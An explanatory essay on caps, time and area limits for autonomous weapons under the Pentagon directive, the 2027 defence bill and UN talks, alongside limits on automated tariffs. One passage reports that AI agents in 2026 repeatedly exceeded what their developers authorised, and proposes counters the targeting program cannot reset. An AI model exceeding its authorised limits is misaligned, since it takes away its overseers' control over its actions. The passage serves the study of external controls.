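Suppose a ship's gun may fire at ten missiles before an officer has to approve each further shot, and 14 missiles arrive, one every two seconds. If each approval takes her six seconds, she can approve one or two of the last four shots in time. The cap would have limited the damage from a faulty gun, but here it lets at least two missiles hit the ship.

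An opponent who knows about the cap can exploit it by sending ten cheap decoys first. Keeping the number secret helps for a while, but the opponent can find it by sending a few more drones each night until the firing stops. Other limits have the same weakness. A missile crew that learns the edge of a permitted area can park 100 metres outside it.

Caps therefore make more sense for attacks than for defence against incoming missiles. If a cap stops an attack on a depot too early, the attack can usually resume the next day, but if a cap stops a ship's gun too early, a missile may sink the ship. A commander could set a high cap for the ship's gun and a low one for drones that hunt vehicles.

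In a trade dispute, a government may benefit from publishing its limits. If it announces that its automatic reply will never exceed the other side's tariff, it helps prevent misunderstandings and gives the rival less reason to fear escalation. But the rival also learns the most it can lose by imposing a tariff, so a published limit does little to deter a government that is willing to accept that loss.

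### Written limits and enforced limits

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorised, so a written instruction alone does not guarantee that a system will stay within a limit. To enforce a cap of ten targets, engineers would put the counter outside the program that chooses them and make sure the program cannot reset it. Trading firms use the same approach when they place independent checks between a trading program and the exchange.

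People don't always follow written limits either. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors asked ten officials about ten military AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although the guidelines encourage it.

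The survey can't show how common these gaps are, because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten in the survey were at an early stage. But the office that helps staff understand the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The guidelines are also only a memo. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has more authority but leaves most of the limits to commanders.

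### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". The directive sets no maximum for either. A drone can satisfy this rule whether its commander intends it to search two square kilometres for ten minutes or a province for a week. The directive also does not limit the number or pace of strikes.

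Its requirements for design and testing are more detailed. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, and lawyers must review each weapon. Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior review, senior officials must check that somebody will monitor changes in its data and surroundings, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

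A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets requires a new senior review. A modification that makes an ordinary weapon autonomous, such as a software update that lets a drone pick its own targets, also requires a senior review unless an exemption applies.

Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out when the current version of the directive appeared that it does not ban autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed drones. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The exemption for supervised defensive weapons also covers weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels, as long as those weapons target equipment.

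Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who determines it. It also noted that the new version replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official said the department made this change only to follow its style guide.

The flexible wording is defensible because the directive covers both a gun that protects a ship for seconds and a drone that searches for hours, and no single time limit would suit both. Under the directive, reducing failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. But a rule based on a commander's intentions can't restrain a commander whose intentions are too broad. The senior reviewers could demand narrower limits, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver.

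### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS. That made the deadline 3 September. The Pentagon had not released a revision by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so any changes remain unknown.

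The Pentagon may have finished the revision without publishing it. It did not announce the targeting doctrine it approved in April, and NDTV notes that the only public edition dates from 2018. Until a new directive appears, the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want a new command for drones and other robotic systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. According to the memo, dated 30 November, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law. Vincent gives no date for the revised directive.

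Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the revision a week after Trump ordered it. In a letter to Hegseth, he warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks.

Gallego argued that if an American drone killed civilians in a country that hosts US forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them. This would give an opponent a reason to deceive a hastily fielded drone into causing such an accident. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked about software that only recommends targets, which the directive does not cover. He wanted answers by 26 June.

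The risk he describes is plausible, since armies already use decoys to mislead drones, but the letter gives no example of an opponent doing this to damage an alliance. The Pentagon could also speed up reviews without loosening limits, for example by approving a drone more quickly if its hardware restricted it to a small area and a few strikes. It is unknown whether the revision does anything like this.

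Suppliers can also impose limits, but only if they are willing to lose the customer. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. In January, Hegseth had ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

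### What the 2027 defence bill would add

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, which the Pentagon could not change by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would write the existing review process into law and require commanders to have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

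The draft is more specific than the directive about supervision. It would require a way for operators to intervene in or end an attack, and a fail-safe that lets them take manual control. Each system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records could be very useful, because a committee that sets a cap of ten currently has little evidence on whether five or 20 would be better.

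The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets. Another section would have the Pentagon study how AI affects soldiers' essential skills.

The draft largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also assigns the checking of these systems to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. Stricter testing rules may achieve little if the office doesn't have enough testers.

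The House committee's version, which it approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the details to the department. The two chambers would have to agree on one text. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) was still tracking the bill on 17 November, two weeks after Democrats won majorities in both chambers.

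The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal behind most of the Senate language on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the committee. The stricter version could therefore have another chance if Congress drops it from this year's bill, though President Trump could veto it.

### Two more years of talks at the United Nations

The UN weapons conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for another two years of work. Government experts will use 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028, they will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

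Part of the dispute was over wording. The Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* says that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the conference's president as saying that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Those delegations were probably worried that negotiations would imply a treaty at the end.

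Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC also wanted. According to Anews, the ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrict the rest. Even a weapon that targets only trucks can kill their drivers, which is one reason to also limit the area and time in which the remaining weapons can operate.

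The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries supporting a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 countries had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the convention has only 128 members and "an instrument" need not be binding.

The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. IANS, citing the Washington Post, reports that the two countries had already forced negotiators to remove safeguards from the draft. One would have required humans to review targets selected by AI. That limit would have been much stricter than anything in the American directive, because it would have ruled out weapons that choose and attack targets without contact with an operator.

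Opponents of a treaty argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate. Campaigners suspect that the military powers just want more freedom to develop the weapons. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German report on the 2021 conference, describes Russia as traditionally unwilling to restrict itself in advance. That year, the American delegation argued that a non-binding text would clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour.

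The legal argument has some merit, because the laws of war already prohibit attacks on civilians with any weapon. But these laws don't specify how long a drone may search or how many targets it may attack without a person's approval. Each army has to set those limits itself, and an army under pressure has a reason to make them loose.

The talks have advanced slowly since the previous review conference in 2021. Governments agreed there only to hold ten days of talks on "possible measures" the following year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Anews reports that before the 2026 conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal form. They now have two years to develop it and must recommend a legal form. But the convention still requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 as well.

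Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as countries did for landmines and cluster munitions. This would not require Russian or American consent, but neither country joined those two treaties, and both would probably stay out of this one. The treaty might still influence their allies and the companies that supply them. Checking compliance would be difficult in any case, because an inspector can count drones much more easily than she can find out whether their software contains a cap.

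### Which trade limits would survive automation?

Trade law already sets several limits in advance. The Section 122 tariff, for example, could not exceed 15% and could last only 150 days unless Congress extended it. Other laws require an investigation or time for public comment. Courts can strike down a tariff that breaks the rules, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026.

An expiry date would work well with automated execution, because once someone enters it in the customs computer, the duty ends at midnight without another decision. But a government can replace an expiring tariff with a new one, as happened when the forced-labour tariffs replaced the Section 122 tariff. This becomes easier if software can prepare new tariffs in an afternoon. To prevent it, a legislature would have to limit the total time that similar tariffs can last, whatever law authorizes them.

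A cap on tariff rates would also remain enforceable, since a customs computer can reject any rate above 15%. But the computer has to add up all the tariffs on a product, because three separate duties of 10% could each pass the check and leave an importer paying 30%.

Notice periods are easier to weaken. Importers need weeks of warning because a ship that left Asia two weeks ago can't take its cargo back, and a factory can't find a new supplier overnight. The government could still argue that the warning is no longer necessary because importers' software can read a new tariff schedule in seconds. Notice would protect importers only if the law set a minimum number of days and made it hard to claim an emergency.

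Automation would weaken courts most as a way to stop a tariff before it does harm. If a program had changed the emergency tariffs every week, it would have set more than 40 rates before the Supreme Court ruled. Judges couldn't hold a separate trial on each rate, so they would have to rule on the law or order that let the program set them. They might suspend that law or order while they considered the case. To judge whether the program had stayed within its authority, they would need a record of the data and instructions behind each rate.

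Courts could still order refunds afterwards, because customs software can work out what each importer overpaid, as it has in the current refunds. An expiry date or a cap would leave less money to refund. But refunds come too late for a company that has already closed, and courts have no equivalent remedy for people a drone kills by mistake.
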